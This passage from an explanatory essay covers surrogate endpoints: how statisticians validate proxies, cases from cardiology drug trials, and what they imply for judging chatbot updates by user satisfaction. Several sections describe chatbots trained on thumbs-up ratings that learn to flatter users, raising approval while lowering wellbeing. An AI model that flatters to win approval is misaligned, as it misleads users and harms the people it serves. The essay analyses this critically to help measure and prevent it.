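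Some trials have relied on an individual-level association alone to justify a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues fault one report for justifying parathyroid hormone as a surrogate because patients with very high levels had more deaths, heart problems and fractures. The evidence for blood pressure is much stronger. Across 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, larger reductions in blood pressure went with proportionally larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. A chatbot company could find an individual-level association between satisfaction and wellbeing by surveying its users once, but it would need many A/B tests measuring both to find a trial-level association.

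Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe how Buyse, Molenberghs and other statisticians turned this idea into a method in 2000. For each past experiment i, researchers estimate the effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and the effect on the target outcome, βᵢ. They plot each experiment as a point and fit a line:

βᵢ = intercept + slope × αᵢ + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in effects on the outcome, across experiments, that the line accounts for. It equals 1 if every experiment lies exactly on the line and 0 if the effect on the surrogate does not help predict the effect on the outcome. A separate individual-level R² measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome are associated among people within the experiments. The interferon trial would supply only one point for the graph, which is not enough to determine the line's slope.

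A/B tests need extra care because most updates have tiny effects and the same users supply both the proxy and the outcome measurements. If the group with the new version happens to contain more cheerful people, satisfaction and wellbeing will both look better. Over many tests, these chance differences can make the measured effects on satisfaction and wellbeing correlate even if none of the updates did anything. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) describes a way to correct for this at Netflix. Analysts estimate how the chance errors in the two measurements vary together within experiments, then subtract this from how the measured effects vary together across experiments. The result is an estimate of how the true effects vary together.

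R² alone is a poor basis for a release decision. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* points out that no real surrogate reaches an R² of 1, and that it is unclear how far below 1 is acceptable. A larger experiment does not solve this problem, because even with enough users to measure an update's effect on satisfaction almost exactly, a company still has to predict the effect on wellbeing from past updates that lie scattered around the regression line.

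### How large a gain is large enough

The surrogate threshold effect turns the fitted line into a rule that a manager can use. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets one predict a benefit on the target outcome with confidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that past updates give this line:

wellbeing effect = 0.2 × satisfaction effect − 0.01

Suppose also that a prediction for a new update has a margin of 0.015 in either direction.

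| Gain in satisfaction | Predicted effect on wellbeing | Range of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.015 to 0.015 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | −0.005 to 0.025 |
| 0.125 | 0.015 | 0 to 0.030 |
| 0.20 | 0.030 | 0.015 to 0.045 |

The whole range is above zero only when satisfaction rises by more than 0.125, so only a gain that large supports release. A company that released every update with a gain would release some with gains between 0 and 0.05, which, according to this line, lower wellbeing on average. The intercept of −0.01 is also a warning sign, because it implies that an update that left satisfaction unchanged would slightly lower wellbeing, whereas *Bivariate network meta‐analysis for surrogate endpoint evaluation* requires a perfect surrogate to have an intercept of zero.

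The A/B test also has a margin of error. If the measured gain is 0.15, give or take 0.04, the true gain could be as low as 0.11, so the update has not safely cleared the threshold. But a strict threshold also causes needless holds. An update with a true gain of 0.10 would probably help users, and a company that insists on confidence will withhold it. How much confidence to require depends on how bad a harmful release would be compared with a needless hold, which cannot be determined from the line.

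Ellenberg's warning that a surrogate may fail for a new class of treatments applies to the threshold too. Manyara and colleagues give the example of renal denervation, a procedure that lowers blood pressure by disabling nerves to the kidneys. The 123 trials tested drugs, so they do not establish that the same fall in blood pressure from renal denervation brings the same benefit.

### The surrogate paradox

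An intervention can improve a surrogate that is correlated with a better outcome but make the outcome itself worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug that suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths from heart disease. The paradox can also arise simply because people differ. Suppose an update pleases most users slightly and a minority a great deal, but extra satisfaction with a chatbot harms that minority, perhaps because it draws them away from friends.

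| | Most users | Minority | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 90% | 10% | |
| Effect of the update on satisfaction | +0.1 | +1 | +0.19 |
| Effect of one point of satisfaction on wellbeing | +0.5 | −1 | +0.35 |
| Effect of the update on wellbeing | +0.05 | −1 | −0.055 |

The update lowers wellbeing by 0.055, but an analyst who saw only the averages would multiply 0.19 by 0.35 and predict an increase of about 0.07. The prediction is wrong because satisfaction rises most among the people the update harms.

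A long record of successful updates would not have prevented the mistake. Suppose each earlier update had raised satisfaction equally for all users. Each would then have raised wellbeing by 0.35 times as much, so every point would lie on a line through zero and the trial-level R² would be 1. The line would still predict a benefit from the new update, even though this update does not raise satisfaction equally for everyone. HH may have differed from earlier updates in this way if its flattery appealed most to people who badly wanted agreement, but no one has measured whether it did.

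With these figures, average wellbeing falls only if the minority exceeds about 4.8% of users. If the minority were 1%, the average would rise by about 0.04 while one user in a hundred lost a full point. Even a perfect measurement of average wellbeing would then support a release that seriously harmed some people.

*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes breaking results down by type of user to look for problems. The method counts a group as fragile if the short-term metric in that group moves in the opposite direction from the long-term outcome across all users. This would miss the harmed 1%, because their satisfaction rises and so does average wellbeing across all users. To find them, a company would have to measure wellbeing within that group, which requires knowing which users belong to it and surveying enough of them.

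Some of the danger is foreseeable without such data. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele suggests asking about any proposed surrogate. Might the treatment harm the outcome directly, without acting through the surrogate? Might the surrogate and the outcome be correlated only because something else causes both? And might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate improves the outcome? If the answer to each is "probably not", the surrogate deserves more trust. The answers are judgments about how the treatment works, so people who know the update and its users well can contribute information that the A/B test doesn't provide.

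### Combining several proxies in a surrogate index

One proxy is unlikely to capture every route by which an update affects wellbeing, but several together might capture most of them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine them. An analyst starts with older data that include several short-term measures, some background facts about each person and the long-term outcome. From these data the analyst builds a model that predicts the outcome from everything else:

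μ(s, x) = E[T | S = s, X = x]

S now stands for all the short-term measures together, X for the background facts, and E for the expected value. The analyst then uses the model to predict an outcome for everyone in a new experiment. This prediction is called the surrogate index, and the analyst compares its average in the treatment group with its average in the control group.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training program in California. They needed only the first six quarters of employment data to estimate the program's effect on average employment over nine years, and their standard errors were 35% smaller than if they had used the actual nine-year results. Technology companies often use a cruder method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes the "autosurrogate", in which analysts take the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiply it by a conversion factor,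 and treat the result as the long-run effect on the same metric.

The index gives the right answer only under certain assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out under three names.

- Unconfoundedness: nothing that influences the results also influenced who received the treatment, apart from the recorded background facts.
- Surrogacy: once the analyst knows a person's short-term measures and background, knowing which treatment the person had does not improve the prediction of the outcome. This is Prentice's decisive criterion, with background facts added.
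- Comparability: the same short-term measures and background go with the same long-term outcomes in the old data and the new experiment.

An A/B test satisfies unconfoundedness by assigning versions at random. Adding more short-term measures makes surrogacy more plausible, because each may capture a path from the update to the long-term outcome that the others miss. Comparability is harder to secure for a chatbot. If the old data come from users of a candid model, high satisfaction mostly reflects good answers. After the company changes the model, the same score may reflect flattery, but an index built on the old data would predict the same long-term outcome in both cases.

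The method also needs older data that include the target outcome. A company with years of usage data can build an index that predicts long-run usage, and many do. To build one that predicts wellbeing, a company would first have to measure wellbeing in at least one large group of users.

### Errors that usually escape detection

Real surrogates rarely satisfy these assumptions exactly, so it matters how much error a small violation causes and whether anyone would notice. Chen studied both questions in simulated experiments, where the researcher sets the true effect and can check every estimate against it. Chen compared seven estimation methods on eleven kinds of simulated data, repeating each configuration up to 2,000 times.

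In the basic setting, an experiment has 10,000 users, each with an even chance of receiving the treatment, and the long-term outcome is available for a fifth of them. The treatment raises the surrogate by 0.3, and each point of the surrogate adds 0.5 to the outcome, so the true effect is 0.15. When the whole effect runs through the surrogate, the index has a typical error of 0.024, compared with 0.071 for an analysis that uses only the users whose outcomes are available.

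Chen then gave the treatment an additional effect that bypassed the surrogate. To see whether an analyst would notice the problem, Chen compared the index with an estimate from PPI++, which uses the available outcomes to correct the predictions. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, that is a warning.

| Share of the effect that bypasses the surrogate | How often the index's 95% interval contains the true effect | How often the warning appears |
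|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 13% |
| 40% | 2% | 63% |

Chen looked for the range of bypassing shares in which the index is unreliable but the warning usually fails to appear. With 10,000 users, the range runs from about 9%, where the intervals start to contain the truth less than 90% of the time, to 37%, where the warning starts to appear in more than half of experiments. With 100,000 users, it runs from 3% to 16%. A larger experiment makes the warning more sensitive, but it also narrows the index's intervals, so a smaller bias is enough to make them miss the truth.

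Chen mapped this range for only one artificial design, but found similar behavior in a real experiment. In that experiment, recorded in the Hillstrom dataset, a retailer sent marketing emails to a random two-thirds of 64,000 customers. The surrogate is a visit to the website, and the outcome is a purchase. The emails raised the share of customers who visited from 10.6% to 16.7%. They also seem to have made visitors more likely to buy, since 6.4% of visitors who had been emailed made a purchase, compared with 5.4% of those who had not. An index that counts every visit equally leaves out this second effect.

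Chen tested the index 500 times, each time hiding the purchase records of a different random 80% of customers and estimating the emails' effect. The index underestimated the effect by 24.9% on average because of a difference of one percentage point among visitors. Its 95% intervals contained the full-data estimate only 7.2% of the time, and the warning appeared in 11.4% of the repetitions.

A much larger experiment can expose such an error. In Criteo's advertising dataset of almost 14 million users, the warning appeared every time. In smaller random samples that Chen drew from the same data, it appeared more than half the time only once the samples reached around a million users. At 100,000 users, the index's intervals contained the right answer just 18% of the time, but the warning appeared in only about a fifth of the repetitions.

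Outdated data caused similar damage. Chen built an index from 50,000 simulated past users, for whom each point of the surrogate added 0.5 to the outcome, then applied it when each point added 0.7. Its intervals contained the true value only 31% of the time. A new chatbot model could strengthen or weaken the link between satisfaction and wellbeing by at least as much.

The surrogate index may be better for release decisions than these problems suggest, because such decisions depend more on whether an effect is positive than on its exact size. Chen simulated companies that each ran 200 small experiments and released every change with a statistically significant gain. Companies that used only the available outcomes lost 84% of the benefit they could have achieved, and those that used PPI++ lost 74%. Those that relied on the index lost only about 40%, because its greater precision let them detect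 more of the good changes.

The result depends on the surrogate moving in the right direction. When Chen made it move in the wrong direction in 10% of the experiments, harmful releases per company rose from 0.23 to 3.16 with the index but stayed below 0.5 with PPI++. The index still lost less of the total benefit, 55% compared with 72% for PPI++. A company that weighs harms and missed benefits equally might therefore accept the index, but one that considers damaging users' lives worse than delaying an improvement has reason to refuse it.

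For estimating the effect itself, Chen recommends PPI++, which requires the company to measure the real outcome in a random sample of users. In simplified form, the estimate is:

effect among sampled users + λ × (predicted effect among all users − predicted effect among sampled users)

The weight λ shrinks toward zero if the predictions are poor, leaving an ordinary comparison of the sampled users. When the surrogate is good, the method reduces the typical error by about 30% in the basic setting. This is far less than the index does, but the method doesn't depend on the surrogate being valid. A chatbot company could apply the method to an A/B test by surveying a random sample of the participants about their wellbeing. The company would still have to wait for wellbeing to change, and the guarantee fails if the people who stop answering differ from those who continue.

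A company that can measure the real outcome for everyone, but not very precisely, can give both measurements some weight. Chou proposes a decision metric of this form:

a × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on the real goal)

Past experiments determine a, which lies between 0 and 1. It is larger when effects on the proxy have closely tracked effects on the goal, and it falls toward zero as experiments become large enough to measure the goal well. Chou designed the method for Netflix, where the goal is a business result such as keeping subscribers. The method would also work for wellbeing if new updates resemble past ones.

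### How training weakens a proxy

That resemblance is hardest to maintain when a company trains its model to raise the proxy. Amudala cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. For example, websites trying to increase clicks can use misleading headlines that leave readers less satisfied.

A last invented example shows how this can happen with a chatbot. Suppose a user's satisfaction with a reply equals its helpfulness plus its flattery, while its effect on wellbeing equals its helpfulness minus its flattery. Among an ordinary model's replies, helpfulness and flattery are unrelated and follow bell curves, but the standard deviation of helpfulness is three times as large. Differences in satisfaction then mostly reflect differences in helpfulness. A reply that scores one point higher on satisfaction is on average 0.8 points better for wellbeing,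 so satisfaction looks like an excellent proxy.

| How the company raises satisfaction by one point | Change in helpfulness | Change in flattery | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks more satisfying replies from the ordinary model | +0.9 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| Trains a model that can increase both qualities equally easily | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Trains a model that increases flattery four times as easily | +0.2 | +0.8 | −0.6 |

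Picking the best of the ordinary replies preserves the link between satisfaction and wellbeing, because those replies have the usual mix of flattery and help. Training can shift the mix toward flattery, because a model can usually produce praise more easily than a better answer to a medical question. Users of the trained model then get more flattery and less help than equally satisfied users of the ordinary one. This violates both Prentice's decisive criterion and comparability, so an index built from the old data will predict a gain in wellbeing that does not occur.

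The example assumes that flattery harms people, and how much it does is a question for the trials of chatbot users. But when OpenAI trained early versions of GPT-4o on users' choices, it saw the same weakening in the link between preference and another kind of quality, ability in science and reasoning.

A proxy can also keep predicting the outcome after people start optimizing for it. For decades, drug makers have picked compounds because they lower blood pressure, and trials have kept finding that these drugs reduce strokes. Most of the ways they found to lower blood pressure happened to be good for patients. A chatbot can please people in many more ways, several of them useless or harmful, so it is probably easier to raise approval without benefiting users.

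A metric kept out of training is a useful independent check only if flattery does not raise it too. A company that trains on thumbs-up ratings and then tests for next-day return may see both improve because the model flatters users more. A better check is to survey some users about their wellbeing in successive A/B tests. If gains in satisfaction bring smaller and smaller gains in wellbeing, satisfaction is becoming a worse proxy for wellbeing.

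### Questions to ask of a metric

A release team can put the theory to use by asking these questions about any metric that it wants to rely on.

| Question | Where an answer could come from |
|---|---|
| Do users with better scores have higher wellbeing? | A survey of users |
| Have updates that raised the metric more also raised wellbeing more? | Many past A/B tests that measured both |
| Is this update's gain large enough to predict a benefit with confidence? | The threshold from those tests |
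| Could the update affect wellbeing in a way that the metric misses? | People who know what changed, and tests of the model's replies |
| Could it raise the metric most among people whom it harms? | Separate results for users at risk |
| Does it raise the metric in the same way as past updates did? | A comparison of old and new replies |
| Did the company train the model to raise this metric? | Its own training records |

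OpenAI could have answered the last question for HH without collecting new data, since it had just added users' thumbs-up ratings to the training reward. Slingshot AI's case for using next-day return as a proxy in Ash rests on an answer to the first question. The company could have begun to answer the second by surveying users on each prompt during its eight test cycles, although predictions from a line fitted to eight points would have a wide margin of error.

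## Drug trials: surrogates that held and surrogates that failed

Many trials in heart medicine measure both a surrogate and the target outcome, because heart attacks, strokes and deaths are common among heart patients and easy to count. The surrogate correctly predicted how patients would fare in some of these trials, but in others test results improved while more patients died.

### Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack

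A heart attack damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and many survivors then have extra beats that start in the lower chambers. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* gives two reasons doctors wanted to suppress these beats. They pump too little blood because they come before the chamber has filled, and they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats well, so doctors hoped these drugs would prevent sudden deaths.

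The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that hope. Its patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*). The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only the patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. They then randomly assigned 755 people to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo.

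In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the early results and found far more deaths among patients taking the drugs, so the investigators stopped both treatments. In the final count, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 on placebo (3.5%) had died after an average of ten months (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
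|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |

Every patient in the trial had already responded to treatment as measured by the surrogate, so a failure to suppress the extra beats is unlikely to explain the deaths. Fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and non-fatal bouts of dangerously fast heartbeat were about equally common in both groups. A trial that tracked only these milder problems would have made the drugs look safe.

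The investigators wrote that they did not know how the drugs killed people, but cardiologists now have a likely explanation. Both drugs slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In muscle that is short of blood, the signal can become so slow and uneven that it circles back and sets off the muscle again, starting the kind of rhythm the drugs were supposed to prevent. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, add that some patients' blood supply may have worsened during the trial, or the drug may have built up in their bodies.

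Other rhythm drugs also failed. Lane and Tinker report that a second part of CAST found similar results for moricizine. In the SWORD trial, 5.0% of patients on d-sotalol died, compared with 3.1% on placebo. D-sotalol acts on a different channel in heart cells from encainide and flecainide, so the harm was not limited to drugs that act on one channel.

A smaller trial shows how researchers can miss such harm even when they have recorded the deaths. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a study of lorcainide, another rhythm drug, in 95 people with suspected heart attacks. Within six weeks, nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide and one of the 47 on placebo had died. Among patients whose heartbeat the researchers could still record in the sixth week, 2 of 24 on lorcainide and 13 of 34 on placebo had severe irregularities. The researchers concluded that the drug worked against irregular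 heartbeats, and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

That comparison left out half of the lorcainide group, just as a survey of a chatbot's current users would leave out people who stopped using it because of an update.

CAST's result also has limits. Karakasis and colleagues note that about 78% of the patients joined within 30 days of a heart attack, and that only about a fifth had hearts that still pumped well. Since the trial, doctors have avoided flecainide in almost anyone with a structural heart problem, although it remains a standard treatment for atrial fibrillation, a different rhythm disorder, in people with otherwise healthy hearts. Karakasis and colleagues argue that some patients with stable disease could take it safely. But their evidence comes mostly from non-randomized studies, and in one large study people with blocked arteries did worse on this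 class of drug than on sotalol.

### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle, including low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). People with more LDL cholesterol have more heart attacks, while people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer. The drug torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles, so it raises HDL cholesterol and lowers LDL cholesterol. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that blocking the protein prevented artery disease in rabbits, and that torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 60% to 100% in early studies in people.

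The ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard statin for lowering cholesterol, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25% in patients on torcetrapib. But the investigators stopped the trial in December 2006, after a median of 550 days, because these patients were doing worse than those on atorvastatin alone. Their rate of heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events was 25% higher (95% confidence interval 9% to 44%), and their death rate was 58% higher (14% to 119%).

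Torcetrapib also had effects with no obvious connection to cholesterol. It raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg, lowered blood potassium and raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body hold on to salt. *High-Density Lipoprotein* notes that the drug raised blood pressure in rats too. Rats do not make CETP, so torcetrapib must have acted on something else.

These side effects probably caused some of the deaths, but the evidence is mixed. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more were less likely to die. But deaths were more common among torcetrapib patients whose potassium fell most, which is consistent with harm through aldosterone. The investigators described the mechanism as unknown and did not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself.

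Later trials of similar drugs make that last possibility less likely. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease* compares four CETP blockers and finds that they differ considerably in their effects on blood pressure, heart disease and deaths. Anacetrapib reduced cardiovascular events in a trial that followed patients for about four years. Investigators stopped a trial of evacetrapib after about two years because the drug seemed to have no benefit, but anacetrapib had not shown a benefit by that point either. Blocking CETP therefore does not seem to be deadly in itself, and torcetrapib's other effects remain the best explanation for the extra deaths.

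*Effect of HDL-Raising Drugs on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (Kaur, Pandey and colleagues, 2014) combined 12 trials of three kinds of drug that raise HDL and found no reduction in deaths. Larger increases in HDL were not associated with fewer deaths either, though only six trials had the data for that comparison. HDL is a good way to identify people at risk, but raising it with a drug does not seem to protect them.

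The harm from torcetrapib was large for public health but very hard to detect. In *Surrogate End Points and FDA Approval*, a 2008 commentary, Psaty and Lumley estimated that the drug caused 12 extra cardiovascular events and three extra deaths for every 1,000 people who took it for a year. At that rate, a million people taking it for a year would have meant 3,000 extra deaths. Psaty and Lumley thought that doctors' voluntary reports of side effects would never have revealed this, since people at high risk of heart disease often have heart attacks anyway. Patients avoided harm on that scale because the company had begun a large trial of the target outcome before seeking approval.

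### Rosiglitazone and blood sugar

Diabetes raises blood sugar and the risk of heart disease. Doctors track blood sugar with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects the average level over the past few months. The diabetes drug rosiglitazone lowered HbA1c in short trials. American regulators approved it on that basis in 1999, and European regulators did so in 2000 (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, 2022).

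In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined the available trials of rosiglitazone and reported more heart attacks among patients taking it. RECORD, a trial designed to study heart disease, followed 4,447 people with type 2 diabetes for six years. Adding rosiglitazone to standard drugs did not reduce hospital stays and deaths from cardiovascular disease, and more patients went into hospital with heart failure. Heart attacks may also have increased, but there were too few to settle the question.

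In 2010 European regulators took rosiglitazone off the market, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept it available under tight restrictions. An independent team later re-examined patient records from the RECORD trial and did not find a higher risk of heart attack than with standard diabetes drugs. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013 but kept the warning about heart failure.

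Rosiglitazone is a weaker example than CAST, and people often describe it as if the heart-attack risk were certain. The heart-failure risk is well established and has a plausible cause: the drug makes the body retain fluid, which strains a weak heart. An HbA1c test cannot detect this effect. Separately, blood sugar is only one of several things that damage the arteries of people with diabetes, and any benefit to their hearts from lowering it with this drug was too small to show up in six years.

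Specialists are therefore wary of HbA1c as a surrogate for heart disease. Schievink, Lambers Heerspink and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Regulating Medicines for Cardio-Renal Disease*, asked 74 regulators, academics and people in the drug industry to rate the accuracy of various surrogates from 1 to 5. HbA1c averaged 2.6 for predicting cardiovascular outcomes. Blood pressure averaged 3.6 and was the only measurement they considered even moderately accurate.

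### Blood pressure across several kinds of drug

High blood pressure injures artery walls, so it causes strokes as well as predicting them. The 123 trials that support the use of blood pressure as a surrogate tested drugs that lower it in different ways. Diuretics make the body pass more salt and water, beta-blockers slow the heart, calcium channel blockers relax the arteries, and ACE inhibitors reduce a hormone that narrows them.

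This variety matters because any single drug could prevent strokes through some effect other than lowering blood pressure. If every drug in the trials had been a diuretic, the benefit might have come from the loss of salt, and a drug that lowered pressure without removing salt might not have prevented any strokes. Four kinds of drug with different side effects are unlikely to share such a hidden benefit, so the lower pressure they have in common is the most likely reason they all prevent strokes.

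Even blood pressure sometimes fails as a surrogate. Schievink and colleagues cite the ALTITUDE trial, in which aliskiren reduced blood pressure but increased the risk of stroke. The patients had diabetes and were already taking another drug that acts on the same hormone system, so the combination may have caused harm that neither drug would have caused alone.

The same survey asked about a hypothetical drug that lowered blood pressure and met every regulatory requirement. Of the 59 specialists who gave a view, 41 would have approved it and 18 wanted a trial measuring heart attacks and strokes first. Support for approval fell significantly when the researchers added that a risk score based on several measurements predicted no protection from the drug.

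### The amount of HIV in the blood

Ciani and colleagues list HIV viral load, the amount of virus in a patient's blood, among the surrogates that regulators accept in place of AIDS as a trial outcome. The virus causes AIDS by destroying immune cells, so a drug that stops it from multiplying removes the cause. Drugs that interfere with different steps in the virus's reproduction have all lowered viral load and kept patients healthier.

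The CD4 count, by contrast, measures the cells that HIV destroys, and a drug such as interleukin-2 can raise it without reducing the amount of virus. Both viral load and CD4 count predict which patients are in danger, but viral load is a much more direct measure of the cause.

HIV drugs have side effects, some of them serious. Viral load still works as a surrogate because untreated HIV usually kills, and controlling it does far more good than the drugs do harm. A surrogate can therefore be reliable even when a treatment causes substantial harm that the surrogate doesn't measure, as long as the benefit it does measure is large enough. When a treatment helps only slightly, a small side effect can outweigh the benefit.

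### Ezetimibe and LDL cholesterol

By the time ezetimibe appeared, trials had shown that statins lower LDL cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. But the trials had mostly tested this one kind of drug, which might have helped for some reason besides lowering LDL. Statins reduce how much cholesterol the liver makes, whereas ezetimibe reduces how much the intestine absorbs.

The FDA approved ezetimibe in October 2002 because it lowered LDL cholesterol. In two 12-week trials with a total of about 1,700 patients, LDL fell about 17% more than on placebo, and the agency's guidance generally required at least 15%. By 2007, yearly sales of ezetimibe, alone or in a pill with the statin simvastatin, had reached $5 billion, though no one had yet shown that it prevented heart attacks.

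The ENHANCE trial then compared ezetimibe plus simvastatin with simvastatin alone in 720 patients who had inherited very high cholesterol. Over two years, LDL fell by 58% with the combination and 41% with simvastatin alone, but the walls of the neck arteries thickened about equally in both groups.

Psaty and Lumley contrasted ezetimibe with torcetrapib. The large trial of ezetimibe's effect on heart disease had begun three years after approval, and in 2008 its results were still years away. A treatment that does no direct damage can still harm people by replacing a better one, and Psaty and Lumley worried that ezetimibe might have done so. If it was useless, thousands of patients had been taking it in place of a statin, or a higher statin dose, that would have protected them.

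The small trials that followed left ezetimibe's effect on heart attacks uncertain. Battaggia, Donzelli and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical Efficacy and Safety of Ezetimibe on Major Cardiovascular Endpoints*, review them and quote earlier critics who called the drug "an expensive tool to provide a cosmetic effect on blood examinations". In one large trial, kidney patients on ezetimibe and simvastatin had 17% fewer major events than patients on placebo, but the statin alone could explain that. Battaggia and colleagues combined seven trials that isolated ezetimibe's own effect. Their best estimate was a 37% higher risk of heart attack, with a confidence interval that ran from 63% lower to five times as high. They saw signs of harm and urged doctors to use the drug much more selectively, although the interval was wide enough to include a large benefit as well as serious harm.

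The full results of the large trial, IMPROVE-IT, appeared about five weeks later. Merck, which sold ezetimibe, paid for the trial. The investigators enrolled 18,144 people who had been hospitalized for a heart attack or severe angina within the previous ten days. All took simvastatin, and half also took ezetimibe. Over a median of six years, LDL averaged 54 mg/dL with both drugs and 70 mg/dL with simvastatin alone.

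| After seven years | Simvastatin alone | With ezetimibe |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, major coronary event or stroke | 34.7% | 32.7% |
| Heart attack | 14.8% | 13.1% |
| Stroke caused by a blocked artery | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| Death from any cause | 15.3% | 15.4% |

Doctors would have to treat about 50 such patients for seven years to spare one a major event. The drug did not reduce deaths, and the investigators had not expected it to, because high doses of statins had not reduced deaths in trials against moderate doses. LDL was a good surrogate for heart attacks in these patients but not for survival.

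### Similar changes in LDL with opposite results

The statin trials also predicted how large ezetimibe's benefit should be. Across 26 of them, with about 170,000 participants, each reduction in LDL of 1 mmol/L (about 39 mg/dL) multiplied the risk of a major vascular event by 0.78. In IMPROVE-IT, LDL was 0.33 mmol/L lower with ezetimibe when the investigators also counted patients who had stopped taking it or had missed their blood tests. The predicted risk is therefore:

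0.78^0.33 ≈ 0.92

The predicted reduction in events was 8%, and the investigators observed 7%. The margin of error on the observed figure runs from 2% to 12%, so the close agreement is partly luck, but the prediction was clearly good.

Torcetrapib is a useful comparison because it also lowered LDL. Psaty and Lumley report that after three months, patients on the drug had LDL levels 19.7 mg/dL (about 0.5 mmol/L) lower than the others. The same calculation gives a very poor prediction for torcetrapib, even allowing for the somewhat different events each trial counted.

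| | Ezetimibe | Torcetrapib |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in LDL beyond a statin alone | 0.33 mmol/L | 0.51 mmol/L |
| Change in events that the statin trials predict | 8% fewer | 12% fewer |
| Change that investigators observed | 7% fewer | 25% more |

Torcetrapib's other effects would have had to raise the risk by about 42% to turn 12% fewer events into 25% more. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that side effects could not have done so much damage, since it estimates that they would have had to increase mortality by about 125%. Most of that figure comes from assuming that the rise in HDL should have prevented 75% of deaths. If raising HDL does nothing, much less harmful side effects could account for the result, so the drug's lack of benefit from raising HDL is compatible with harm from its side effects.

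Lowering LDL benefited patients on ezetimibe but not those on torcetrapib, so a regulator who either always trusted LDL or always distrusted it would have misjudged one of the drugs. In 2008, *Lessons from Torcetrapib* argued that doctors should never recommend changing a risk factor without specifying the drug and the patients, and gave ezetimibe as an example of a drug to which the evidence from statins did not extend. The principle was sound, even though ezetimibe turned out to work. If the FDA had required the IMPROVE-IT results before approving ezetimibe, patients who needed more than a statin would have waited over twelve years for a drug that modestly reduced their risk.

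LDL cholesterol predicted the result of IMPROVE-IT, but artery wall thickness in ENHANCE, a two-year trial of 720 people, did not. ENHANCE also misled people because artery thickness sounds like the better surrogate, being biologically closer to a heart attack than a cholesterol level is, as Psaty and Lumley observe. A test of whether a chatbot's replies encourage emotional dependence likewise sounds close to user wellbeing, but developers still need evidence that its scores track wellbeing.

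### Which lessons apply to chatbot updates

The reliable surrogates measure something that causes the disease. Retention is more like HDL, because coming back to a chatbot does not in itself improve anyone's life. Some other metrics do measure a cause, but only of certain outcomes. Wrong answers about medicine lead some people to make bad decisions about their health, so a large fall in factual errors is a good reason to expect fewer such decisions, but not to expect less loneliness.

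A treatment can also change what a measurement means. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (2025) gives the example of fluoride, which increased bone density in people with osteoporosis while fractures rose. Dense bone is usually strong, but the dense bone that fluoride produces is brittle. Kaur and colleagues mention a similar suspicion about CETP blockers, that the extra HDL particles may not work properly. Chatbot ratings have much the same problem, because users can give a thumbs-up to flattery as well as to good advice.

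The biggest difference from medicine is that a model update can have more side effects. Torcetrapib was a single molecule chosen to block a single protein, and it still changed blood pressure, potassium and a hormone. A general update to a chatbot can change its tone, advice and willingness to disagree on every subject users raise, so its developers have less reason than a drug company to assume that effects outside the metric are small. Most updates also make a good product only slightly better, so they lack the large benefit that outweighs the side effects of HIV drugs.

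AI companies have one advantage over drug companies in that they can read what their product does. Engineers can give the old and new models the same thousands of prompts and compare the replies, whereas no one could look inside a patient and list everything that torcetrapib was doing. Some updates are also narrow. A change that only helps the model read spreadsheets is unlikely to damage a user's friendships, so a company can reasonably release it because users complete more of their tasks.

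Evidence from different kinds of interventions would be as valuable for chatbots as it was for blood pressure, but a long record of A/B tests may not provide it. If 20 updates all raised satisfaction by making answers more accurate, surveys of their users would be of very little use in judging an update that raised it with a warmer personality. To get this evidence, a company would need to test warmer, briefer, more talkative and more candid versions as well.

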